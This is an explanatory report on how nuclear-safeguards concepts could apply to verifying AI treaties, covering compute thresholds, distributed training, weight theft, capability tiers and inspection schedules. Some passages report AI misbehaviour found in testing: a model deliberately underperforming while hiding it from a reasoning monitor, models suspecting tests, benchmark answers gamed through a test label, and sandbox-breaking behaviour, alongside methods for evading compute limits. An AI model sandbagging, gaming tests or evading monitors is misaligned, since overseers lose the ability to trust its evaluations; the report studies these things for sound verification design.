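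Counting in H100-equivalents also hides differences between chips. Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, counts as just under a third of an H100, so fifty A100s and sixteen H100s both come to about 16 H100-equivalents. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), the fifty A100s have 4,000 gigabytes of memory in total and the sixteen H100s only 1,280, so the older chips can hold a much larger model. The H100s can double their speed by using 8-bit floating-point numbers, a format the A100s don't support. Rahman, who works at MIRI, finds that the A100 is often the best choice for someone evading the rules, because it is cheap and plentiful. He recommends limits on memory as well as speed.

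Old chips eventually no longer need to be counted. *Article VI* of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies puts the working life of an AI chip at only a few years, whereas plutonium-239 takes about 24,000 years to lose half its atoms. A hidden stock of chips would lose its value unless its owner could replace them, so MIRI's draft controls chipmaking equipment more tightly than the chips themselves.

### The case for counting

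The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons to verify AI through computing power. The most capable models need a lot of it, large data centres are relatively easy to detect, governments can withhold chips, inspectors can measure capacity, and few firms control the supply. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm, but about 90% of the most advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan. Inspectors could therefore count most new chips as they leave a few factories.

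In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) compared the likely obstacles to verifying AI treaties with those that governments overcame in nuclear arms control. He considered rules on training with very large numbers of specialised chips. Inspectors would check compliance through mechanisms on the chips themselves. Companies would worry about secrets and governments about cost, and there would be few legal precedents. He concluded that preparation could reduce each problem to a level that governments had managed before. For example, nearly all states have told inspectors where their nuclear energy plants are, so disclosing a data centre's location should be tolerable.

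His conclusion depends on that preparation, which includes ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them. The UN board reports no agreement on whether such methods are possible between rival states. The most optimistic experts estimate that developing them would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

The number of chips is also growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, in about 800,000 chips. MIRI's draft would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, or about six or seven of these chips. If inspectors lost track of one chip in a thousand, the missing 800 would be enough for 125 clusters at the limit.

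Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 tools the IAEA uses. The tool closest to counting plutonium is the physical inventory listing, an itemised report of all the nuclear material at a site. Her AI version is a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre, including chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment. She rates its near-term feasibility as low because no international body has the authority to demand it.

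She gives higher ratings to tools that need no such authority. She rates a public database of news, patents, company announcements and chip shipments high, since researchers could build it without anyone's consent. She rates voluntary reporting by developers medium. But a developer with something to hide can choose not to report its work and keep it out of the news. Krawec's low rating for inventories is based more on politics than on the difficulty of measurement, and it would change if governments signed a treaty like MIRI's.

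### Limits and triggers

Rahman also lists the main legal thresholds. The table sets them beside MIRI's, which come from the articles on the book's website, including *Article IV* of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies:

| Rule | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents in a cluster | The chips must be in a monitored facility |
| MIRI draft, training | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance; inspectors may refuse, monitor or pause the run |
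| MIRI draft, training | Over 10^24 FLOP, or over 10^23 for further training of an existing model | Banned |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP | Safety evaluations and adversarial testing |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Transparency and incident reports; penalties of up to $1 million |
| US Executive Order 14110, ended January 2025 | Over 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 if mainly on biological sequences | Report to the government |

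Only MIRI's draft contains arms-control limits. The European and Californian laws let a developer train a model of any size if it accepts the accompanying duties. The American order, no longer in force, did the same.

None of these thresholds works quite like an SQ, which sets how large a loss inspectors should be able to detect. A state may legally hold a thousand SQs of plutonium under safeguards. The legal thresholds are more like the line at 5 effective kilograms in the 1972 template, above which a facility may get more than one routine inspection a year. MIRI's 10^24 could serve as an SQ if inspectors aimed to detect any unexplained computation of that size.

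But the IAEA based the SQ on an estimate of how much material a bomb requires, and there is no such estimate for AI. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous model, so they chose a low figure. Developers have already passed it. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24. Baker and colleagues warn that proving a model took fewer than a given number of operations doesn't prove that the rule addresses the danger.

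The thresholds for ordinary training in the table also vary a hundredfold, from 10^24 to 10^26. That partly reflects their different purposes, since a ban on superhuman AI and a duty to report incidents need not start at the same point. Still, the NRDC's and IAEA's figures for plutonium differ by a factor of only about eight.

### Why a fixed number ages

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation, through better algorithms and better data. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years:

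compute needed = compute needed today ÷ g^t

If the computing power needed for a capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that needs 10^24 FLOP today will need about 1.1 × 10^23 in two years. The table shows the result for other rates, and how long it will take until the capability needs only 10^22 FLOP, below which MIRI's draft requires no report.

| Yearly improvement | FLOP needed after two years | Years until 10^22 is enough |
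|---|---|---|
| 2.23× | 2.0 × 10^23 | 5.7 |
| 3× | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4.2 |
| 6× | 2.8 × 10^22 | 2.6 |
| 10× | 1.0 × 10^22 | 2.0 |
| 16× | 3.9 × 10^21 | 1.7 |
| 60× | 2.8 × 10^20 | 1.1 |

Published estimates span this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study for a rate of 2–6× a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5×. The main method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives 6×, while its direct comparisons of models range from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10× that the paper calls quite unreliable. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60× from a weighted average and 16× from the median of the same data.

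Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews many of these figures and gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2× and 50×. Data are scarce because companies often keep their training compute secret and few benchmarks stay useful for long. Naive comparisons can also give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival model, Grok 4, and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extending that monthly gain over a year would imply a 240-million-fold improvement.

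Researchers also disagree about where the savings come from. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some of the most important innovations save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. It estimates that the gain over a decade could be as little as 20× for a run of 10^16 FLOP, compared with the 22,000× that an earlier study found for the field as a whole. Epoch AI calculates from the paper's results that the gain is 2.23× a year for runs of about 10^23 FLOP. If this is right, part of the measured progress happened because developers kept building bigger models, and a cap on training would slow it. But the paper's experiments stop at 10^18 FLOP, so applying the results to runs at least a hundred thousand times larger is a big extrapolation. Better data may also explain much of the progress, and a cap on training runs would not stop people from improving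 their data.

Some of the faster estimates include distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Distillation helps people copy a dangerous capability with less compute once it exists, though it doesn't help them build a model more capable than the best existing one. A threshold meant to contain a dangerous capability therefore has to allow for distillation.

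A plutonium threshold does not go out of date this quickly, because the physics of plutonium does not change. The NRDC objected decades ago that the IAEA's figure was eight times too high, and the figure is still the same. A compute threshold would drift by that factor of eight in about 23 months at 3× a year, or 14 months at 6×.

### Can governments keep revising the number?

Governments could update the computing threshold, as Baker suggests, and MIRI's draft would let the treaty's technical staff change the limits. The IAEA can also change the significant quantity in principle, though it has had much less reason to.

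It isn't always clear which way to move the threshold, though. The *International AI Safety Report* says training compute for the largest models has grown about 5× a year, and that the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP. According to Wasil and colleagues, the most powerful models in 2024 used about 10^25 FLOP, which is the EU's threshold. A regulator would have to raise the threshold to cover only the few largest models, but lower it to keep covering everything as capable as the largest models of 2024.

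In a law that only triggers duties, a poorly chosen number is a nuisance. Some harmless models get extra paperwork and some worrying ones avoid it until the regulator changes the number. A poorly chosen number is more serious in an arms-control limit, because the limit has to fall as training becomes more efficient, and it soon reaches amounts of hardware that inspectors can't find.

MIRI chose its limit of 16 H100-equivalents partly because a cluster of that size would need two years to reach the banned 10^24 FLOP. Suppose efficiency improves 3× a year and the treaty's staff lower the training limit to match. After two years, they would have to cut the cluster limit to fewer than two H100s to keep the two-year margin. If efficiency improved 6× a year, they would have to cut it to less than half of one H100. Yet according to the notes to Article V, data centres with 100,000 chips are easy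 to find, and finding those with 10,000 is probably manageable. Whether those with 1,000 can be found is uncertain, and finding those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

MIRI proposes slowing this progress. Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would restrict research that makes AI more capable or more efficient, improves AI chips, or makes it easier to train across scattered hardware. Rahman assumes that such an agreement would cut software progress to 50% a year. At that rate, the computation needed for a given capability would take more than eleven years to fall from 10^24 FLOP to 10^22, so the thresholds could last.

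This would be much more intrusive than safeguards. A state with an additional protocol has to declare certain nuclear research but doesn't have to stop it. Inspectors would also have to search for undeclared activity again, this time among people who may need only a modest number of chips. If governments want a durable compute limit, they probably have to accept something like MIRI's research ban, which is much harder to ask for than a count of chips.

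### Splitting a training run

A developer could also try to stay below the limits by spreading its chips across many buildings. Training normally requires chips to exchange data constantly over very fast links, which is why developers put them in one place. A family of methods called DiLoCo reduces the traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then the sites combine their changes, which they can compress before sending, and continue. Rahman estimates that the links between sites could run at less than 100 megabits a second, an ordinary broadband speed, instead of the 400 gigabits a second or more in a modern data centre.

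He simulated developers who use only clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents, with up to two years for each run:

| Training compute | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent in one efficient data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

(The smallest set-up slightly overshoots its target.)

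The last column shows how much the method wastes at large scale. Averaging the work of many separate copies loses efficiency, and small sites lack the memory for a large model, so they overtrain a smaller one. Rahman concludes that distributed training can produce models as capable as today's best. But by his adjusted figures, $3.8 billion buys the equivalent of about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly what GPT-4 took in 2023. Better algorithms since then would help both distributed and centralised developers.

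The simulation is more convincing at the bottom of the table. Two sites with 16 H100s each is a modest setup, and the largest published DiLoCo run that Rahman cites reached 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of MIRI's limit. For larger runs, he has to extrapolate from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model.

Under Article II of the draft treaty, chips that work together over a network count as one cluster wherever they are, so Rahman's two sites would already break the rules. But inspectors would have to discover that two small, unremarkable sites were training the same model.

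The IAEA faces a similar problem with protracted diversion, which it tries to detect by adding up a year's losses. AI inspectors would have to add up chips across an entire country, including chips that a developer rents. The review *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a developer could divide a run among several cloud companies, as money launderers divide deposits to stay under reporting limits. It also cites one critic, Mueller, who says that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that controlling it would mean controlling all distributed computing.

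That claim goes too far as long as the best models need thousands of specialised chips. Distributed training needs even more of them because it is less efficient. Rahman estimates that a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about three times as much when distributed as it does in a single data centre. He rejects monitoring internet traffic, which evaders can disguise, and favours a registry of chips, backed by whistleblowers, surprise inspections and intelligence work. Distributed training therefore weakens thresholds based on the size of a site but makes a national inventory of chips more useful.

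### Computing after training

Training compute is also becoming a less complete measure of what a model can do. After the initial training, developers improve a model through post-training, which can include teaching it to reason through problems step by step. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models gained about as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times the training compute. A model trained with 10^23 FLOP might match an older one trained with 10^24 on those tests.

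MIRI's draft treaty partly covers this with its lower cap of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. The same cap applies to any training of a model that existed before the treaty, so the owner of an old model could not keep improving it freely.

The draft has no similar limit for inference. A developer can often get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer, and Rahman notes that extra inference can substitute for extra training. The extra inference doesn't change the model's weights or add to its training total. A user with ten thousand chips can therefore get more out of a model than a user with ten, even though the recorded training FLOP are the same for both.

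A count of chips captures that difference, but it can't show whether the chips are training a banned model or answering customers' questions. Article VII of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would therefore have inspectors monitor chip use continuously. Inspectors could slow the links between chips to prevent large-scale training while still allowing inference, or require operators to switch off chips that inspectors can't verify. The article also provides for treating clusters differently according to how likely they are to run AI and how sensitive they are for national security, but it gives no formula for turning those factors into an amount of inspection.

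## Can inspection follow how dangerous a model is?

The IAEA ranks nuclear material by how much work a state would still need to do to make a bomb from it. AI inspectors could similarly rank models by how much each one could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. Two models that took the same computing power to train could then get very different amounts of inspection.

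### Weights as direct-use material

The finished weights of a dangerous model resemble direct-use material, because whoever has them needs only suitable hardware to run the model. Chips and training data are more like natural uranium, since a developer still has to use them to train a model. A weaker model is closer to low-enriched uranium, because much of the work is done and further training or better tools might make it dangerous.

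Spent fuel has a rough counterpart in AI. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Fable's safeguards include classifiers that detect risky requests. When they block one, an older Claude model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

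A customer has to get past a model's safety classifiers, but a thief who copied the weights could run the model without them. Like the radiation from spent fuel, the classifiers stop some people much better than others. Inspectors should therefore rate the weights by what the model can do with its safeguards off.

The nuclear comparison fails here because AI models can be dangerous in different ways. The IAEA can put all nuclear material on one scale because it is worried about one kind of weapon. A model may be excellent at finding software flaws but useless in a laboratory, so inspectors would need to assign it a separate tier for each danger. The highest of these tiers could determine how tightly the developer must guard the weights, and the others could determine which customers the developer has to vet.

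### Copies leave no gap in the accounts

A store that loses 8 kg of plutonium holds 8 kg less, even if measurement errors hide the loss. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. Inspectors could list every file before and after the theft and find no difference, so there would never be any material unaccounted for.

Copying is also fast. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in a little over two hours, then make as many more copies as they wanted. Inspectors accounted for Iraq's reactor fuel after the 1991 war, but inspectors who recovered a stolen model could not show that it was the only copy.

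Inspectors would have to rely on equivalents of seals and cameras, such as records of who opened the files and limits on how much data can leave the building. If the machines holding the weights could send out only 1 megabit per second, the same theft would take about three months. That limit might work for a model in storage, but probably not for one that serves millions of customers.

Companies have been slow to reach this kind of security. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) cites a scale of five security levels from the research organisation RAND. No company had then reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff. Some have tightened their security since. OpenAI now encrypts saved copies of its flagship model, Astra, and has tightened control over access to them, according to its safety report, the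 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). But these measures protect a developer from outsiders, while safeguards are meant to detect cheating by the party that runs the site. That party would hold the encryption keys.

Someone can also copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, without access to the weights. OpenAI has reported more attempts at this, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. An inspector checking the data centre would see only customers asking questions.

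### Who sets the danger levels

Developers now grade their own models. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. Anthropic has its own thresholds, including CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons. The table combines OpenAI's published ratings, the ratings in Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026), and the November judgements that the blogger thezvi describes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

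| Developer and danger | Top level | Has a model reached it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber | Critical: without human help, finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems; or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Yes: GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) and GPT-6 Cyber (November) |
| Anthropic, cyber | Tier 2: runs complete operations alone, developing new attacks and adapting as it goes | No: Mythos 5.2 (November) |
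| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering alone | No: OpenAI treats Astra as High, meaning it could help novices create known threats |
| Anthropic, biology and chemistry | CB-2: replaces the rare experts needed for new weapons | No: Mythos 5.2. In September, Mythos 5.1 was at CB-1, meaning it could help someone with basic training make a known weapon |

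The two companies' scales are similar for biology but harder to compare for cyber. Astra and Mythos 5.2 both score at or near the maximum on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Yet OpenAI puts Astra at its top level, while Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 has not reached Tier 2. Astra may be better at the other steps of an attack, or Anthropic's standard may be stricter. Without a common scale, outsiders can't tell which. The IAEA would have the same difficulty if each country chose its own significant quantity.

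Each company makes the final judgement itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes an internal Safety Advisory Group that may consider such decisions, overseen by a committee of the company's board. For biology, OpenAI starts with four tests of whether a model can give practical laboratory help:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
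| 322 questions on virology problems | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| 108 questions on published lab procedures | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| 60 questions on know-how that experts rarely write down | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| 156 questions on unpublished lab procedures | 36% | 48% | 63% |

The thresholds come from the scores of human experts. Astra passed three of the four after the adjustment for refusals, so OpenAI treated it as High. For the Critical level, OpenAI used four tests of biological design, such as predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells. Astra passed none of them. OpenAI admits that it had difficulty setting thresholds for three of these tests, and it chose them after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts.

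Anthropic's November judgement on biology relied partly on an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to work on a problem using Mythos 5.2. Graders thought the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same results without it, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. But no team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic did not say what result would have changed its judgement on either biology or cyber.

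If a developer decides what a score means after seeing it, neither an inspector nor a rival can check that the developer applied the rule fairly. That is a serious weakness in a scheme for allocating inspection. Under nuclear safeguards, a state knows before inspectors arrive that 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium is one significant quantity (SQ).

Outside organisations do some of the testing. Before Astra's release, SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested the model, and the security firm Irregular tested it for cyber risks. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, an AI testing organisation, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2. But outsiders can run tests without confirming a model's tier. In September, Anthropic reported that METR's findings fitted its assessment of automated AI research. Anthropic claimed no such support for its judgement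 on biology, which it held "with some uncertainty".

Governments can also act on their own view of how dangerous a model is. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their capabilities, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 after Anthropic added classifiers that blocked more cybersecurity tasks.

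### Tests compared with uranium measurements

A laboratory can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample to well within 1%, and a second laboratory should get the same answer. Tests of AI models are much less precise. On a test with 60 questions, a model that would get 80% right in the long run can easily score anywhere from 70% to 90% by chance.

Refusals add more uncertainty, because developers train models to decline dangerous questions. On the 60-question test, Astra's scores imply 38 right answers and 16 refusals or incomplete answers. Counting those 16 as correct gives 90%, and leaving them out gives 86%. Had the model answered all 16, it would have needed ten right to reach the 80% threshold. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in its adjusted scores to safety training, and thinks the test may now be too easy to distinguish between models.

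Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, such as giving it better instructions, more time, more attempts or extra software. Measuring uranium's enrichment has no equivalent step. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks when OpenAI counted the best of four attempts at each. OpenAI describes its results as a "lower bound", since someone else might get more out of the model.

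Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to complete the attack. OpenAI therefore thinks Astra's perfect score may be inflated. In a biology test, some early versions of Astra inferred that only one of five answers was right from a label in the test software containing the words "single_true". OpenAI has dropped that test.

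Recent models also increasingly suspect when they are in a test, which makes it harder to predict how they will behave elsewhere.

A dishonest developer could make inspection harder by telling a model to do badly on tests. When OpenAI tried this with Astra on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, the model's accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide what it was doing, a program that reads the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. It had caught nearly all of those made by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to underperform in secret. An inspector relying on a developer's version of a model would have the same problem.

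A precise threshold doesn't help much if the measurement is too uncertain to show whether it has been crossed. One of Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research is whether AI doubles the company's rate of progress. thezvi cites an estimate of 1.88 times, with a 95% range of 1.62 to 2.28, so the true figure could be above or below the threshold. The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models.

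These errors make low scores less reliable than high ones. If a model completes a dangerous task under controlled conditions, that is strong evidence that it has the ability. If it fails, the testers may not have found the right method. Inspectors should therefore raise a model's tier as soon as it scores high, but require much more evidence before lowering it.

### Compute first, tests later

A capability tier reflects potential harm more closely than a count of operations does, but developers assign it late. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cyber. In August 2026, after tests and expert assessments of Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. After further tests, it confirmed that rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. By August, OpenAI was already working with the model without knowing how much protection the weights needed, and it had to pause any work that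 did not meet its new safeguards.

The tier may also rise after testing. Uranium enriched to 4% stays at 4% until someone enriches it further, but a customer can get more out of a model by writing better software around it or giving it more computing time. Some teams in Anthropic's exercise had trouble with the software and tools rather than with the model. If Anthropic fixed those problems, the same weights might score higher.

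For these reasons, Belfield recommends using training compute as a first filter. He accepts that regulating by capability would be more direct, but developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it. By then someone may have stolen or misused it. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts, so it can notify a regulator, submit a risk assessment and secure its buildings in advance. Outside evaluators can then test the model, and the regulator can use their results to decide whether to allow its release.

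For AI, a compute threshold could give inspectors the right to inspect a model, and test results could determine how much they inspect it. The 1972 template for nuclear safeguards similarly separates the maximum inspection effort allowed from the effort the IAEA actually uses. The burden of inspection would be small, because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs and each makes only one or two a year.

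A compute filter could still miss a dangerous model. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training across many sites. A small model built only for biology might also be more dangerous than a much larger general one. Regulators could set lower thresholds for such models and test a sample of those below the threshold, but they would first have to know the models exist.

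Another objection is that if low scores meant less inspection, developers would have a reason to test their models badly and, if they set the thresholds themselves, to choose lenient ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy. Companies may have good reasons to revise thresholds as they learn more, but an inspectorate would need to set its own thresholds and choose its own tests.

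Inspectors would also have to confirm that the model they tested was the one deployed. Baker and colleagues treat this as a large part of the problem, because a developer could submit one set of weights for testing and deploy another. Their warning about compute limits also applies to test scores, since a test may measure the wrong thing.

The combined method is still better than either measure alone. It gives inspectors advance notice of most of the models they should worry about, and saves them from treating every large model as equally dangerous. To make up for the delay in testing, developers would have to guard the weights produced by every large training run as if the model were dangerous until the results came in, which would be expensive for models that turned out to be harmless.

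### When the weights are public

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. Both models took more computation to train than MIRI's draft treaty would allow. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, such as an H100, so someone running it could stay far below the draft's limit for unmonitored clusters.

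After a model's weights are published, inspectors have no site to visit and no list of users to check. The developer can't recall the model or add a classifier to copies that other people hold. Users can also retrain it to remove its refusals or improve its skills, so its tier may rise when nobody can respond. Scrutiny therefore has to come before release, and the limit for open release has to leave a margin for later improvements.

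Open weights do help verification in one way, because anyone can repeat the developer's tests. Independent researchers could show that the developer had set a model's tier too low, but by then a dangerous model would already be public.

Nuclear safeguards avoid this problem by controlling material instead of knowledge. Inspectors do not try to find every copy of a weapon design, because a design is useless without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Once a dangerous model is public, hardware is the only scarce ingredient that inspectors can still count. They might notice someone running the model on thousands of chips, but not a small group using one chip to plan an attack.

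## How often would AI inspectors have to look?

The IAEA bases its inspection deadlines on conversion time. For AI, the counterpart is the interval between a breach of an agreement and a usable dangerous system. If the breach is a banned training run, the interval begins when the run does, and its length is roughly:

conversion time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip)

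Chips do not reach their top speed in practice, partly because they spend time waiting for data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives 40% of top speed as an example of the average during training. At that rate, an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful 16-bit operations a second. A thousand H100s would take about 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft treaty allows for one training run. A hundred would take about 289 days.

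| H100s working together | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

Like the IAEA's estimates, these times assume that the state has everything else ready, including data, software and staff. Real projects would often take longer, because runs fail and developers have to start again.

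Training could also be much quicker. An H100 using 8-bit numbers at half its top speed does about 10^15 operations a second, which cuts the 29 days to 12. MIRI used this faster rate when it calculated that 16 H100s would need two years. A developer who starts from an existing model might need only 10^23 FLOP of further training, which 1,000 H100s could do in three days even at the slower rate. And if algorithms improve 3× a year, a model that takes 29 days to train now would take about ten days next year.

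The end point is a bigger source of doubt, because the AI interval ends when a training run reaches 10^24 FLOP and nobody knows whether the resulting model would be dangerous. The IAEA's interval, by contrast, ends with finished parts for a bomb.

Someone who steals a finished model doesn't have to train anything, so the conversion time is only the couple of hours it takes to copy a trillion weights over a fast connection.

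### From conversion time to a schedule

Nuclear inspectors can meet their timeliness goals and still give no warning. Equally loose deadlines would be a worse mistake for AI, because a state could copy a trained model's weights to many places within hours. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative*, an article on the national security website War on the Rocks, that detecting a training run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning."

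AI inspectors would have one advantage, which is that cutting the power stops a training run at a declared site, whereas a state that has taken plutonium keeps it until someone takes it back. If a treaty let inspectors order a shutdown, governments would need much less warning than they do for the theft of a significant quantity (SQ) of nuclear material.

Suppose inspectors want to discover any breach by the halfway point of the conversion time. The illustrative schedule below assumes a training limit of 10^24 FLOP. It gives conversion times for both speeds of an H100, but times inspections using the faster one.

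| Case | Conversion time | Latest useful discovery | What could be timely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished dangerous weights | About 2 hours | About 1 hour | Prevention: limits on outgoing data and on access to the files |
| Declared cluster of 100,000 H100s | 3–7 hours | About 1½ hours | Continuous monitoring, with authority to stop a run |
| Store of 100 H100s | 117–289 days | 58 days | A visit every eight weeks, with seals or meters between visits |

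By the same rule, monthly visits are frequent enough for up to about 195 H100s, weekly visits for up to about 835, and daily visits for up to about 5,800. Above that, inspectors would need instruments that monitor continuously. These numbers depend heavily on the limit. If a treaty banned only runs above 10^26 FLOP, monthly visits would be enough for nearly 20,000 chips.

Monthly visits would be far too infrequent for the large cluster. Even at the slower speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 10^26 operations in a month, a hundred times the limit. But inspectors could lengthen the conversion time instead of visiting more often. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into "pods" of, say, 128 chips. Chips within a pod could exchange data at full speed, while the connections out of it would be fast enough to answer users' questions in text but too slow for training. A single pod would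 need 91 to 226 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a visit every six weeks would be timely.

Inspectors could check this arrangement by looking at cables and network equipment, without seeing any code. But the limits might also block services that produce images or video. The arrangement could also fail if developers learn to train over slower connections, which DiLoCo methods are designed to allow. Inspectors would then have to keep lowering the permitted speed, and at some point ordinary use would suffer.

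A limit on outgoing data also slows the theft of finished weights. If copying them takes three months, a check every six weeks could catch a thief halfway through. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping the weights of important models in a few closely watched data centres, but they warn that security strong enough to stop the most capable states may take many years to develop.

Even at the small store, which looks like the easiest case, visits work only if something has recorded what happened between them. If the chips are in storage, seals can show that nobody has plugged them in. If they are in use, inspectors need a power meter or a log that covers the whole period.

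A state could combine ten stores of 100 chips into a cluster of 1,000, which could finish the run in 12 to 29 days. The inspection schedule should therefore depend on how many chips the state could bring together, physically or over a network, and not on the size of each store. Inspectors could visit a random selection of stores at short notice, as the IAEA does with similar reactors. Baker also suggests making each site keep its chips for a minimum period before shipping them. Otherwise an operator could always claim that the chips an inspector asked to see had just left.

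None of this covers chips that inspectors don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides the whole job into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips into monitored facilities, and finding existing hidden chips. A visiting schedule helps with the first task and, at chip factories, partly with the second. It doesn't help with the third, because only the owner of a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips knows when the month starts.

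### What the proposals prescribe

No proposal gives a full inspection timetable by type of site. MIRI's draft treaty requires continuous verification at every declared cluster and varies only the methods from site to site. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need ongoing physical access to the chips at first, though better controls built into the chips might later allow fewer inspections.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, draws on past treaties to recommend a mix of remote monitoring and on-site inspection. In an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control agreements, international inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other directly. The paper therefore proposes relying mainly on a permanent monitoring network, fed by data on power grids,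 chip exports and cloud services and by voluntary reports from data centres. Inspectors would make routine visits only to "top-tier facilities", and would go elsewhere when a government asked or the data showed an anomaly.

They don't say what makes a facility top-tier or how often inspectors would visit it. By the calculation above, the most important sites would need far more than routine visits, and power-grid data would probably be too coarse to reveal a run of a few hours at a data centre that is always busy.

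Their case for automatic triggers is stronger. Some treaties let a government demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected cheat at short notice, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that governments tend not to do so when the suspect has a powerful ally. An alarm that sends inspectors automatically avoids this problem, but inspectors would also have to investigate false alarms. If a network watched 500 sites and raised a false alarm at 5% of them each month (the IAEA's own ceiling for its statistical tests), there would be 300 false alarms a year.

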